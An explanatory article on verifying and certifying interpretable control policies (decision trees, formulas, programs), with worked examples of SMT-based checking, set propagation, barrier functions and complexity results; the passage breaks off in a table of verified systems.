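# Certifying the safety of readable control policies in rarely seen states

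## Control policies, readable policies and certification

A control policy is the rule a machine uses to choose its next action from its current state. A thermostat's policy is just to heat below the set temperature and stop above it, while autopilots and walking robots use much longer ones. Engineers still write many policies by hand, but over the past decade more and more have come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy towards whatever earns a higher score. The result is typically a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands of fitted numbers that mean nothing to a person reading them.

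Other policies are short enough to read. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a 59-line program that lands a simulated spacecraft. They argue that such code can be "reviewed, audited, and certified" in ways that a network of about 10,000 numbers cannot. Such claims are common in research on readable policies and are plausible for the rule itself, but safety depends on what the rule does to a physical system, including in states it seldom enters.

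### A policy with three leaves

Cart-pole is a standard test problem in control. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. All possible combinations of these four numbers make up the state space. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a widely used simulated version, a run fails once the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of its track.

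Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety verification of decision-tree policies in continuous time*, control the cart with a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests that lead to a "leaf" holding an action. Written out, it takes three lines:

```
if angle ≤ −0.014:                push left
else if angular speed ≤ −0.201:   push left
else:                             push right
```

Angles are in radians and negative to the left, so the first line applies to any leftward lean of more than about 0.8 degrees. The controller evaluates the tree every 0.02 seconds and applies the same push in between.

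The effect of the push depends on the dynamics, the equations that govern how the cart and pole move. If x is the state, π the policy and f the dynamics over one interval, the next state is f(x, π(x)). Applying the same formula to each new state gives the one after it, for as long as the machine runs. The policy and the physical system together form the closed loop, and whether the pole falls depends on both.

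Anyone can work out this tree's action in any state with at most two comparisons. Suppose the pole leans 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the right and is falling further at 1 radian per second. The tree's action is a push to the right, and by the equations of motion that Schilling and colleagues use, the pole stops short of 10 degrees and swings back. At 2 radians per second from the same angle, the same leaf gives the same push, but the pole passes 12 degrees about three decisions later. The border between states from which the pole recovers and states from which it doesn't lies somewhere between those two speeds. The tree doesn't show this border, and a weaker motor would shift it without any change to the policy.

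A reader can see that no line of the tree mentions the cart's position or speed, so the controller will do nothing special as the cart nears the end of its track. The same omission would be much harder to spot in a neural network. Working out whether the cart actually runs off the end requires the equations. Schilling and colleagues' proof for this tree does not settle this, since it covers only the pole's angle and angular speed.

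### Kinds of readable policy

Besides trees, *Program Machine Policy* (2023) lists state machines, symbolic expressions and programs as structured ways to write a policy. The trees are mostly axis-aligned, meaning each test compares one state variable with one threshold. Such a tree divides the state space into boxes and assigns one action to each.

A formula policy computes its action by arithmetic. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete one for mountain car, a problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. With x for the car's position and v for its speed, the policy scores three actions and takes the highest:

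```
left:    0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
none:   −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630
right:  −0.763x +  8.237v + 0.054
```

For a car at rest near the valley floor (x = −0.5), the scores are 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so the car drives right. If it is rolling left at 0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it drives left. The formula roughly pushes the car in the direction it is already rolling, which is a sensible way to get out of a valley, but it takes some work to see this from the nine numbers.

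Short programs add conditions and memory of past readings. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from earlier work that controls a simulated racing car. The program holds the engine speed near one target when the car is within 0.001 of the centre of the track and near a slightly lower target otherwise. It calculates each correction as a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated past error and the latest change, the standard form of an industrial controller.

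A state machine has a few modes and explicit conditions for switching between them. Rajabpour and colleagues give the example of a car boxed into a parking space. It drives forward and to the left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front, switches to a mode that reverses to the right, and repeats this until it has cleared the obstacle and can straighten up. The mode acts as a memory, so identical sensor readings can lead to different actions. Anyone analysing such a policy therefore has to count the mode as part of the state.

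There are several ways to produce such policies. Trees are hard to train directly, because gradient-based learning depends on how a small change in each number alters the result, and a small change to a hard threshold usually alters nothing. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) use hard thresholds to compute actions but replace them with a smooth curve to compute the training adjustments. In *In Search of Trees*, Demirović, Schilling and Lukina (2024) instead search through all trees up to a given size, with thresholds taken from a grid. They run candidates in a simulator and keep the tree that reaches the goal fastest. With 100 candidate tests and two actions, there are 16 million trees with three tests in a fixed shape. The method is practical only because a recorded run often shows that other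 trees would have behaved identically, so the search can skip them. Genetic programming, an evolutionary search over expressions, can also produce formulas, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes it among its methods.

Distillation starts from a network that already performs well and trains a simpler policy to imitate it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, the best-known version for trees, to produce policies that a verifier could handle. In the first round, the network controls the system, the program records each state with the network's action, and an algorithm fits a tree, called the student, to these records. In later rounds, the student controls the system, the network labels each state the student reaches with the action it would have taken there, and the algorithm fits a new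 tree to all the data collected so far. The cart-pole tree above was produced by VIPER and then pruned by hand to remove redundant branches. A proof that the network is safe would not cover the tree, because the tree is a different policy and needs its own proof.

Language models are the newest source of readable policies. Guo and colleagues kept a population of ten candidate programs, had the model rewrite and recombine the better ones, and gave it statistics on how landings failed. The winning program tests altitude first (above 0.6, between 0.2 and 0.6, below 0.2) and then speed, drift and tilt. Its logic is easy to follow, but it fell short of the passing score in 30 per cent of runs. For simulated robots, *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a list of meaningful quantities to compute from the state, then uses a numerical search to fit the weights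 that turn those quantities into motor commands. For video games, the model writes the whole program and revises it after each game. In Pong, one revision replaced "move to where the ball is" with "move to where the ball will be in five ticks" and halved the margin of error that the paddle tolerates, after which the score rose from −8 to +18.

### What counts as readable

There is no agreed measure of readability. The most useful distinction comes from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, who was writing about prediction models. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the inputs and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He notes that this can refer to either the effort of working out a single output or the size of the whole model.

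A tree can be easy to follow for a single decision but too large to read as a whole. The same paper by Schilling and colleagues includes a tree of 177 nodes, 89 of them leaves, for steering a small drone. A single decision takes at most ten comparisons, which anyone could do by hand, but the paper omits the drawing of the tree because it is too large. Lipton concludes that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and that no class of model is readable by nature. Kohler and colleagues use running time per decision to measure how easy a single decision is to follow, and file size to measure how easy the whole policy is to read. They first rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code so that the comparison is fair.

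A person who can work out one decision can explain, after an accident, why the controller braked when it did. A claim about all states needs the whole rule, so the term "readable policy" is best kept for a policy whose entire decision rule a person can read and work through by hand. Many distilled trees don't meet that standard. Marton and colleagues report that VIPER's trees have 1,000 nodes, while their own average about 50, and say that trees of VIPER's size are better suited to systematic verification than to human reading. Readability and verifiability are easy to confuse because people cite the fact that a policy is a tree as evidence of both.

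### Verification, testing and certification

All three start from a specification, an exact statement of what must always or never happen. For the cart-pole tree, Schilling and colleagues specify that the pole must stay within 0.06 radians of vertical if the run starts in a stated set of nearly upright states.

Testing means running the policy on chosen or sampled cases and checking the results. The same researchers simulated two seconds of balancing from the corners of the starting set and from 100 random points inside it. The angle stayed within the limit every time, although some runs came close to it. Verification means proving mathematically that the policy meets the specification for every state in the set. The researchers also did this, by computing an enclosure around all the states that the closed loop can enter, and the result holds for unlimited time. The proof rules out exceeding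 the limit even from starting points that were not simulated, but only for the equations it assumes, which include a frictionless track.

A high average score is weak evidence about a control policy's worst case. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, took cart-pole trees with near-maximal scores and tried to prove them safe for 200 steps. None passed, and for one tree the proof held for only 27 steps. Their method is conservative, so a failed proof doesn't show that the pole would actually fall.

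In certification, an authority or assessor accepts, on documented evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This evidence can include both proofs and test reports. The assessor also has to ask whether the equations match the machine and whether the specification left anything out, such as the end of the track.

Reading a policy resembles step-wise checking, which tests whether the policy picks an unsafe action in a given state without considering what follows. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) contrasts this with checking whole trajectories, and points out that a policy can pass at every step and still violate safety over a long run because small errors compound. Step-wise checking catches a rule that accelerates toward an obstacle straight ahead, but it misses the case of the pole rotating at 2 radians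 per second, which falls even though pushing right is the sensible action.

### Poorly covered regions

A region of the state space can be poorly covered because training rarely visited it, because few test runs passed through it, or because nobody has recorded data from it. A region can have one of these gaps without the others. Gymnasium starts every cart-pole run with all four state variables within 0.05 of zero, which covers about 0.5% of the permitted combinations of angle and position. Early in training the policy constantly drops the pole, so the training history includes many falls. The finished policy keeps the pole nearly upright, so test runs from the usual starts contain almost no steep angles. Ten thousand more of these runs would provide little evidence about how the policy handles a pole at 10 degrees.

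Recorded data matter most where people can't experiment freely, as in medicine. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the records, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The data didn't show what would happen to them under ordinary care, which is what they would get if a hospital used the model to decide who could wait.

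A readable policy prescribes an action in every rarely seen region of the state space. For example, the "push right" leaf of the cart-pole tree covers every angular speed above −0.201, and the printed rule does not show which part of that range is based on experience.

Outside disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a worn bearing, can push a system into rarely seen states, and so can the policy's own actions. An image classifier's mistake doesn't affect the next image, but in a closed loop a slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unusual state, where the policy had fewer training examples and is more likely to err again. Kohler and colleagues found that, in distillation, students trained only on states the expert had visited generally did worse than students whose own states were included in the training data, probably because the first group never learned what to do after their own mistakes.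 Additional ordinary training doesn't reliably fix this because, as König and colleagues note, it samples the states that lead to rare violations only by chance, and possibly never.

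## How a proof can cover states nobody has tested

A proof works on whole sets of states at once, while a test run passes through only one sequence of them. Decision trees suit this approach because each leaf covers a box of states and assigns them all the same action. If the equations of motion are simple enough, a verifier can work out in one calculation where all the states in the box lead, including those that no training run or test reached.

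An example small enough to do by hand has a single number x as its state and a policy with two leaves:

```
if x ≤ 0:   u = +1
else:       u = −1
```

The next state is x + 0.5u. Runs start anywhere in [−0.2, 0.6], and a run fails if x ever leaves [−1, 1]. From 0.6, the state goes to 0.1 and then alternates between −0.4 and 0.1 forever. Simulating this run shows that the policy is safe from only one of infinitely many starting points.

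### Asking a solver for a failing run

One way to settle it for all of them is to write down what a failing run would look like, as a logical formula, and have a program called a solver search for numbers that fit. If there are none, no run fails. For one step of the example, the formula is:

```
−0.2 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.6
and ( (x0 ≤ 0 and x1 = x0 + 0.5) or (x0 > 0 and x1 = x0 − 0.5) )
and ( x1 < −1 or x1 > 1 )
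```

The first line describes the start, the second describes the policy and the dynamics, and the third describes a failure. The two alternatives in the second line put x1 between 0.3 and 0.5 or between −0.5 and 0.1. Neither range satisfies the third line, so the formula has no solution. Programs that handle such mixtures of logic and arithmetic are called SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories").

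For k steps, the formula repeats the middle line once per step:

```
Start(s0) ∧ Step(s0, s1) ∧ … ∧ Step(sk−1, sk) ∧ ( Bad(s0) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sk) )
```

*Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, introduced the method in 1999 under the name bounded model checking, for systems with finitely many states, such as digital circuits. One example in the paper is a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts, but a design error makes each shift feed in a one instead of a zero. The solver returns a counterexample in which the register is full of ones and stays full for ever. The method finds counterexamples quickly, and it finds the shortest ones, which are the easiest to understand.

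Its weakness, as Biere and colleagues point out, is that a property can hold in every state up to the k-th and fail in the next one, unless the run has looped back to a state it visited before. In a system with finitely many states, some k is always large enough, because every run must eventually repeat a state. With continuous quantities such as angle and speed, there is generally no such k.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, which introduced VIPER, applied the method to trees. For cart-pole, this limit meant that the formula covered only ten steps, or a fifth of a second at the usual 0.02 seconds per step. For a simplified game of Pong, the researchers avoided the limit by having the solver check that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps, the longest that the slowest allowed ball can take to go down and up again. The same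 proof then applies to the next 40 steps, and so on indefinitely.

Such formulas can also encode neural networks. Most networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) encodes each unit with one yes-or-no variable for whether its input is positive, so a network of 100 units over ten steps needs 1,000 such variables. The cart-pole tree has three leaves, so over ten steps there are at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of leaves to rule out, and the solver can discard most of them early.

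### Propagating sets of states

Another technique follows all the runs forward together. If S₀ is the set of starting states, the set of states after one more step is always

```
S(i+1) = { f(s, π(s)) : s in S(i) }
```

For a tree whose leaves have boxes R₁ to R_L and actions a₁ to a_L, this breaks up into a short calculation for each leaf, which König and colleagues use in their verifier:

```
S(i+1) = union over all leaves j of  f( S(i) ∩ R_j , a_j )
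```

In words, the verifier splits the set at the tree's thresholds, applies each leaf's action to its piece, pushes each piece through the dynamics, collects the results and repeats. In the example, the threshold at 0 cuts the starting set into [−0.2, 0] and (0, 0.6], where a round bracket means that the endpoint is left out. The left piece gets +1 and moves to [0.3, 0.5]. The right piece gets −1 and moves to (−0.5, 0.1]. The next steps go the same way:

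```
start     [−0.2, 0.6]
step 1    (−0.5, 0.1]   and  [0.3, 0.5]
step 2    (−0.5, −0.4]  and  [−0.2, 0.5]
step 3    (−0.5, 0.1]   and  [0.3, 0.5]
```

The sets after steps 1 and 3 are identical, so the calculation would only repeat from here. No run ever leaves (−0.5, 0.6], so three steps of arithmetic prove the policy safe for unlimited time. Mathematicians call this a fixpoint.

Now suppose that training left a fault in the tree, a third leaf that gives +1 when x exceeds 0.599:

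```
if x ≤ 0:            u = +1
else if x ≤ 0.599:   u = −1
else:                u = +1
```

Runs that start above 0.599 jump to about 1.1 and fail. Their starting points form a sliver 0.001 wide in a starting interval 0.8 wide, or one start in 800, and no other run enters the sliver. If a tester samples 100 starting points uniformly, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − 1/800)¹⁰⁰, or about 88%. Set propagation finds the sliver in the first step, because it splits the set at thresholds that include 0.599, and the piece (0.599, 0.6] maps to (1.099, 1.1]. The solver also finds it directly and returns a failing run such as x0 = 0.6, x1 = 1.1. The width of the sliver makes no difference to either method. A reader would probably notice the odd last line too in a tree with three leaves, but the calculation works the same way on a tree with 89 leaves.

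The verifier can also work backwards from failure. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, recommends forward sets for checking a system from a stated worst-case start, and backward sets for finding the states from which safety is guaranteed. With the faulty tree, every state above 0.599 fails at the next step, and no state from −1 up to 0.599 ever leads to a state above 0.599. The backward calculation therefore divides all of [−1, 1] into states that stay safe and states that fail. This is more useful than a forward set for poorly covered regions, because it includes states that the system would reach only after a disturbance.

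### Sets the system never leaves

The third technique does without following runs. It looks for an invariant set, a set I that satisfies three conditions:

```
every starting state is in I
if s is in I, then f(s, π(s)) is in I
no unsafe state is in I
```

A run that starts in I is still in I after one step, and therefore after every later step. In the original example, I = [−0.5, 0.6] works. Its left part [−0.5, 0] moves to [0, 0.5] and its right part (0, 0.6] moves to (−0.5, 0.1]. Both results lie inside I, so calculating one step is enough to prove safety for all time. With the faulty leaf, the same check fails because 0.6 moves to 1.1, which is outside I.

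The choice of I determines which states the proof covers. If a gust of wind puts the system at x = 0.9, the proof based on [−0.5, 0.6] no longer applies. A proof based on the whole safe interval [−1, 1] would cover that state, and this interval is also invariant here because both halves land between −0.5 and 0.5. In most physical systems, however, the set of all permitted states isn't invariant. For instance, the pole falling at 2 radians per second in the previous section was still within its limits but could no longer recover.

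In higher dimensions, it is often easier to describe an invariant set by a function than by its borders. A barrier function, also called a barrier certificate, assigns a number B(s) to every state such that

```
B(s) ≤ 0                  for every starting state
B(s) > 0                  for every unsafe state
B(f(s, π(s))) ≤ B(s)      for every state
```

Since B never rises along a run, a run that starts where B is at or below zero can't reach a state where B is positive. *Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (2025) describes the zero level of B as the barrier between the two regions. For the example, B(x) = max(|x| − 0.6, 0) works. It is zero on [−0.6, 0.6] and above 0.4 wherever |x| exceeds 1, and every step from outside [−0.6, 0.6] brings x closer to the middle. Under the faulty tree, the step from 0.6 to 1.1 raises B from 0 to 0.5,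 which violates the third condition.

Finding such a function is the hard part. A lemma in *Co-Buchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2023) guarantees that every safe system that moves in discrete steps has one, but its construction uses the set of all reachable states, which the verifier was trying to avoid computing. In practice, an engineer chooses a form for B, such as a polynomial, and uses an SMT solver or sum-of-squares optimisation to find the coefficients. Sum-of-squares optimisation tries to prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

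Relaxing the third condition also helps. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses "K-inductive" certificates, which are checked over K steps at a time, while classical certificates are checked over one. In the example, the function |x| rises from 0 to 0.5 in a single step, so it fails the ordinary condition, but after two steps it is never larger than at the start.

*BarrierBench* (2025), a collection of 100 systems for testing whether language models can propose barrier functions, describes finding such functions as a job for people who know both control theory and the existing tools. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) also have a language model write the candidates, then pass each condition either to an SMT solver or to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. On 81 fixed candidates, this combination verified 22 that SMT solvers alone left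 unresolved. Using a language model to guess the function doesn't compromise safety, because a wrong function fails the check. Other researchers train a neural network to serve as B, but someone then has to prove that the network meets the three conditions. Marzari and colleagues note that this method shifts the burden of verification without removing it.

A Lyapunov function is similar, but it proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state. If the target is 0, the function V must satisfy V(0) = 0 and V(s) > 0 everywhere else in some region around 0, and it must fall along every run. In continuous time, this last condition is ∇V(s) · f(s, π(s)) < 0, where f now gives the rate of change of the state. The example is safe but has no Lyapunov function, because x keeps alternating between two values and never settles. If the formula u = −x replaced the tree, the next state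 would be 0.5x, and V(x) = x² would fall to a quarter of its value at every step. Any region of the form V(s) ≤ c inside which V always falls is an invariant set, so a Lyapunov function can also prove safety.

The VIPER researchers computed such a region for cart-pole. They set V(s) = sᵀPs, a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables, and chose the weights P to suit a linear approximation of the system. They then used sum-of-squares optimisation to find the largest level of V below which V provably keeps falling.

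### Enclosures and false alarms

All the sets in the example are exact because its dynamics only slide intervals to the left or right. The cart-pole equations contain sines and products, which turn a box into a curved shape that no computer can store exactly. A verifier replaces this shape with an enclosure, a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain it. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, neither does the curved shape. If the enclosure does contain unsafe states, they may be among the extra states it added, so the failed cart-pole proofs by König and colleagues may be false alarms.

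The extra states arise easily. Suppose two state variables a and b each lie between 0 and 1 and are always equal, and the next step computes a − b. The true result is 0. But a box records only the range of each variable, so it includes the impossible state a = 1, b = 0, and the verifier has to allow for any result from −1 to 1. The step after that starts from this inflated set and inflates it further. Marzari and colleagues observe that the looseness grows with the number of steps, which is the main reason a proof over a long run is so much harder than one over a few steps.

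Other shapes enclose the motion more tightly than boxes do, but lose more precision at the thresholds. A zonotope is a symmetric shape described by a centre and a list of directions, and it can record that a and b are equal. König and colleagues point out that linear dynamics turn one zonotope exactly into another. But a tree's threshold, which cuts a box exactly, generally cuts a zonotope into pieces that aren't zonotopes, so the verifier has to enclose those pieces in new zonotopes. König and colleagues used boxes for cart-pole and zonotopes for mountain car.

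Another remedy is to cut the starting set into small parts and verify each separately. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) does this to get tight bounds from large starting sets, and König and colleagues divided the mountain car's starting positions into 16,384 intervals. An engineer can check whether an alarm is real by simulating runs from the flagged starting states. A failing run confirms the alarm. If no run fails, the alarm may still be real, since the failing states may be as rare as those above 0.599 in the example.

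Trees pose a particular difficulty because they can send neighbouring states far apart. Under the two-leaf tree, the states 0 and 0.001 go to 0.5 and −0.499, so the gap between them grows from 0.001 to 0.999 in one step. Under the formula u = −x, it would shrink to 0.0005. Schilling and colleagues compare trees with neural networks on this point. A network that outputs a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, usually gives similar actions in similar states, so a set of states stays together as it moves. A tree can split the set at every threshold the set straddles, and the verifier then has to follow each piece separately.

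Over k decisions, a tree with L leaves can split a set of states into as many as Lᵏ pieces, or about 850 billion for the three-leaf cart-pole tree over 25 decisions. The actual number is far smaller, because most sets fall entirely within one leaf and the verifier needn't split a set between leaves that have the same action. Schilling and colleagues found that the difficulty depends less on the size of the tree than on how often the sets lie across a boundary between different actions. A five-node tree that keeps the system hovering around a threshold, as a balancing policy does, can be harder to verify than a larger tree whose thresholds the system crosses once.

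Networks have the advantage in this comparison only where the action is continuous. A network that scores "left" and "right" and takes the action with the higher score switches abruptly, and so does a readable formula that chooses the same way. The mountain car formula from the previous section switches between left and right along the slanted line 1.732x − 39.067v + 0.521 = 0. Such a line cuts a box into pieces that aren't boxes, so set propagation can be harder for a formula with nine numbers than for a tree with nine thresholds.

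### Violations between decisions

A controller acts at intervals, but the machine keeps moving in between. Suppose a drone has to stay below 1 metre and its controller decides every 0.2 seconds. At one decision, the drone is at 0.99 metres and rising at 1 metre per second, and the controller sets a downward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared. At the next decision, its height is 0.99 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.99 metres again, but halfway between the two it was at 1.04 metres, which is over the limit. An analysis that computes the drone's state only when the controller decides would pass this controller as safe.

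Schilling and colleagues built their algorithm to close this gap. It keeps a list of sets of states still to explore and passes each set down the tree. If the smallest box around the set lies wholly on one side of a threshold, the whole set follows that branch. Otherwise, the algorithm cuts the box in two and sends each half down its own branch. When a piece reaches a leaf, the algorithm applies that leaf's action and solves the equations of motion for the piece with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in time and the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error. Evaluating this model over the whole period between decisions gives a set containing every state the system can reach in that period, which the algorithm compares with the unsafe states. Evaluating it at the end of the period gives the set that goes back into the tree for the next decision.

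The algorithm cuts boxes rather than the more precise Taylor models because cutting a curved shape exactly is very hard. Most of the method's error comes from these cuts. Boxes also make it easy to check whether one set lies inside another. If every newly computed set at the start of a decision lies inside sets that the algorithm has already explored, it has found a fixpoint and the proof holds for unlimited time. For the cart-pole tree, this happened within half a second of simulated motion, or 25 decisions. This shortcut only works if the equations don't change with time, so it wouldn't apply to a machine that burns fuel and gets lighter.

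### How hard the problem is in general

Whether trees are easier to verify than networks depends on whether the question concerns one decision or a whole run.

For one decision, a typical question is how far the state can be misread before the action changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, answer it for classifiers by going through the leaves one at a time, and the same calculation works for policies. If a leaf's box runs from l to r in some variable, a state with value x in that variable needs to move by

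```
0        if x is between l and r
x − r    if x is above r
l − x    if x is below l
```

A leaf's distance is the largest change that any one variable needs to reach it, and the safe margin is the smallest distance among leaves with a different action. For example, the cart-pole tree pushes right at an angle of 0.1 and an angular speed of 1. To reach the first "push left" leaf, the angle has to fall to −0.014, a change of 0.114, and to reach the second, the angular speed has to fall to −0.201, a change of 1.201. The tree therefore pushes right in every state where the angle and angular speed each differ from their original values by less than 0.114. The computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes, so it remains practical even for a tree with thousands of leaves.

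Verification becomes harder when many trees vote or add up their outputs, as in a random forest. The result then depends on the combination of leaves, and K trees with n leaves each have up to nᴷ combinations. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check but every known general method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. Chen and colleagues show that the time is also limited by (2Kn)ᵈ, where d is the number of state variables, so the problem remains manageable for cart-pole, which has four. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) trains ensembles with a restricted structure, called large-spread, that are fast to verify for any number of state variables. A person still could not read a hundred trees at once, even if the ensemble can be verified.

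The one-decision question is NP-complete for ReLU networks as well. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the result holds even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. The problem is hard because each unit can be on or off. Fixing which units are on reduces the network to linear arithmetic, which computers handle quickly, but m units have up to 2ᵐ on-off patterns. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem is therefore easy if the number of units is small and fixed. A very small network can thus be easier to check than a large ensemble of trees.

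In the worst case, even a single decision tree is hard to verify in closed loop. Schilling and colleagues study whether a system controlled by a tree reaches a given set of states, and they find that this is hard to determine even when the next state is just the current state plus the action. Over a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. Over unlimited time it is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly for every tree.

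Their proof of undecidability shows that a tree can simulate a computer with two counters. Two of the three state variables act as the counters, and the third holds the number of the current program line. The tree's tests on the third variable lead to the part of the tree for that line. If the line is "add one to the first counter", the leaf's action adds one to the first variable and one to the line number. If it is "jump to line 7 if the first counter is zero", the tree tests whether the first variable is at most 0 and picks the action that changes the line number accordingly. It has been known for decades that machines with two counters can carry out any computation, and that no algorithm can tell for all of them whether they will ever stop. An algorithm that could predict every tree-controlled system could tell this, so no such algorithm exists.

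The same limits apply to neural-network controllers. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann use the same construction to prove that reachability is undecidable for networks with three inputs and six hidden layers, or a single hidden layer if it is wide enough. Akintunde and colleagues had already proved undecidability by simulating a different kind of computer. They also showed that checking properties over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as the limited-time problem for trees.

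| Question | Single tree | Many trees combined | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | Time proportional to size | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Closed loop, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | At least as hard as for a single tree | PSPACE-hard |
| Closed loop, unlimited time | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

These results concern the worst case over all policies, and individual policies can still be easy to certify. The example with x + 0.5u has practically the same dynamics as the undecidable problem, and its proof took one line. Schilling and Zimmermann describe a class of dynamics, including simple models of adaptive cruise control, for which a program that checks one step, then two, then three, and so on will eventually find any failure that exists. The program may run forever if the policy is safe.

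According to the theory, a policy can be hard to verify even if it is a tree. A single decision is easy to verify, but over a whole run even a very simple tree can produce behaviour of any complexity.

### The equations behind the proof

Suppose the motor in the example is four times as strong as the engineers assumed, so that the next state is x + 2u. The policy is still the original two-leaf tree. Starting states from −0.2 to 0 now move to between 1.8 and 2, and those above 0 move to between −2 and −1.4. Every run fails at its first step. The earlier proof contained no mistake, but it assumed the weaker motor.

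Engineers can guard against part of this by proving safety for a range of machines. If the next state is x + gu, with g anywhere from 0 to 1, the lower half of [−1, 1] moves to [g − 1, g] and the upper half to (−g, 1 − g], and both stay within [−1, 1]. The policy is therefore safe at any motor strength up to twice the assumed one. It fails beyond that because a run that starts at 0 moves to g, which is then greater than 1. The proof can cover disturbances in the same way. If a gust can shift the state by up to 0.1 at each step, [−0.5, 0.6] is no longer invariant, but [−0.6, 0.6] is. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* includes both disturbances and sensor errors in its sets for this reason. The guarantee applies only if the real motor and gusts stay within the chosen ranges.

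Sometimes the equations a proof needs are not available. The VIPER researchers proved that a decision tree never loses at their simplified version of Pong, but they couldn't attempt this for the original Atari game because they didn't have its dynamics. They think it is reasonable to assume that the dynamics of most real robots are known.

The equations are least certain to be accurate in rarely seen states, because engineers fit and check them against measurements, and few measurements come from those states. The ten-step proof for cart-pole has this problem in a mild form, because it uses a linear approximation of the equations that is good only while the pole is nearly upright. The approximation replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which overstates the sine by less than 1% at 12 degrees and by about 21% at 60 degrees. It is most accurate in the states that ordinary test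 runs already cover, and it gets worse towards the larger angles, where a proof would be most useful.

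## Proofs attempted on learned trees and generated programs

Much of the work on proofs about learned trees builds on VIPER, the distillation method from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Besides collecting the states that the student tree reaches, VIPER gives each recorded state a weight:

```
weight(s) = V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a)
```

V(s) is the score the network would collect from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the score it would collect if it took action a first and then carried on as usual. The weight is therefore the score lost by taking the worst possible action in s. When the pole is upright, a wrong push loses almost nothing because the next push can correct it, but when the pole is about to fall, a wrong push ends the run. VIPER samples the records in proportion to these weights before it fits each tree, so a few records of dangerous states can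 outweigh many records of safe ones. The weighting can't help with states that no run has visited.

The weights also keep the trees smaller. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score in the Atari game Pong, while the older method without weights needed 7,967. The researchers had no equations for Pong, so they only calculated how far the state could be misread before the tree's action changed. At five random states, they found margins between 0.5 and 2.8, which are not evidence that the tree chose good actions.

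### VIPER's proofs for Pong and cart-pole

The researchers could prove more about a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. Their 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test runs, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball started close to one side, the paddle swung back and forth and could fail to reach it in time. The researchers removed this failure by finding the region where the tree took a plainly bad action and adding one test at the root to override it. Making the paddle one unit longer also removed the failure.

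With either change, the solver found no further counterexamples, so the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with a vertical speed between 1 and 2 units per step. The original network did not lose from the starting state from which the tree had lost, but the researchers could not tell whether it would lose from another.

The cart-pole tree had one test and two leaves, and had to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right. The proof covers every starting state in which all four variables are within 0.05 of zero, but only for ten steps and only under the linearised equations. It therefore rules out little beyond the crudest failures, since in Gymnasium's version of the problem a controller that always pushes the same way takes about nine steps to drop an upright pole.

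The researchers also tried to prove stability, which has no time limit. They found that a cart-pole tree wasn't stable despite its perfect score, which only requires the pole not to fall. The network it imitated wasn't stable either. They then distilled a new tree from a classical controller designed for stability, with a linear formula in each leaf instead of a fixed push. They proved this tree stable for at least the states with all four variables within 0.03 of zero, a narrower range than that of the ordinary starting states. The method considers only the leaf that contains the upright position, so the proof doesn't cover the tree's other leaf.

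### Longer runs from small starting sets

Schilling and colleagues verified trees for four systems over longer runs:

| System | Nodes in the tree | Starting states | Length of run | What they proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 177 | Two horizontal coordinates within 0.05 of zero, height and speeds exactly zero | 30 decisions | The drone stays in its corridor and reaches the end |
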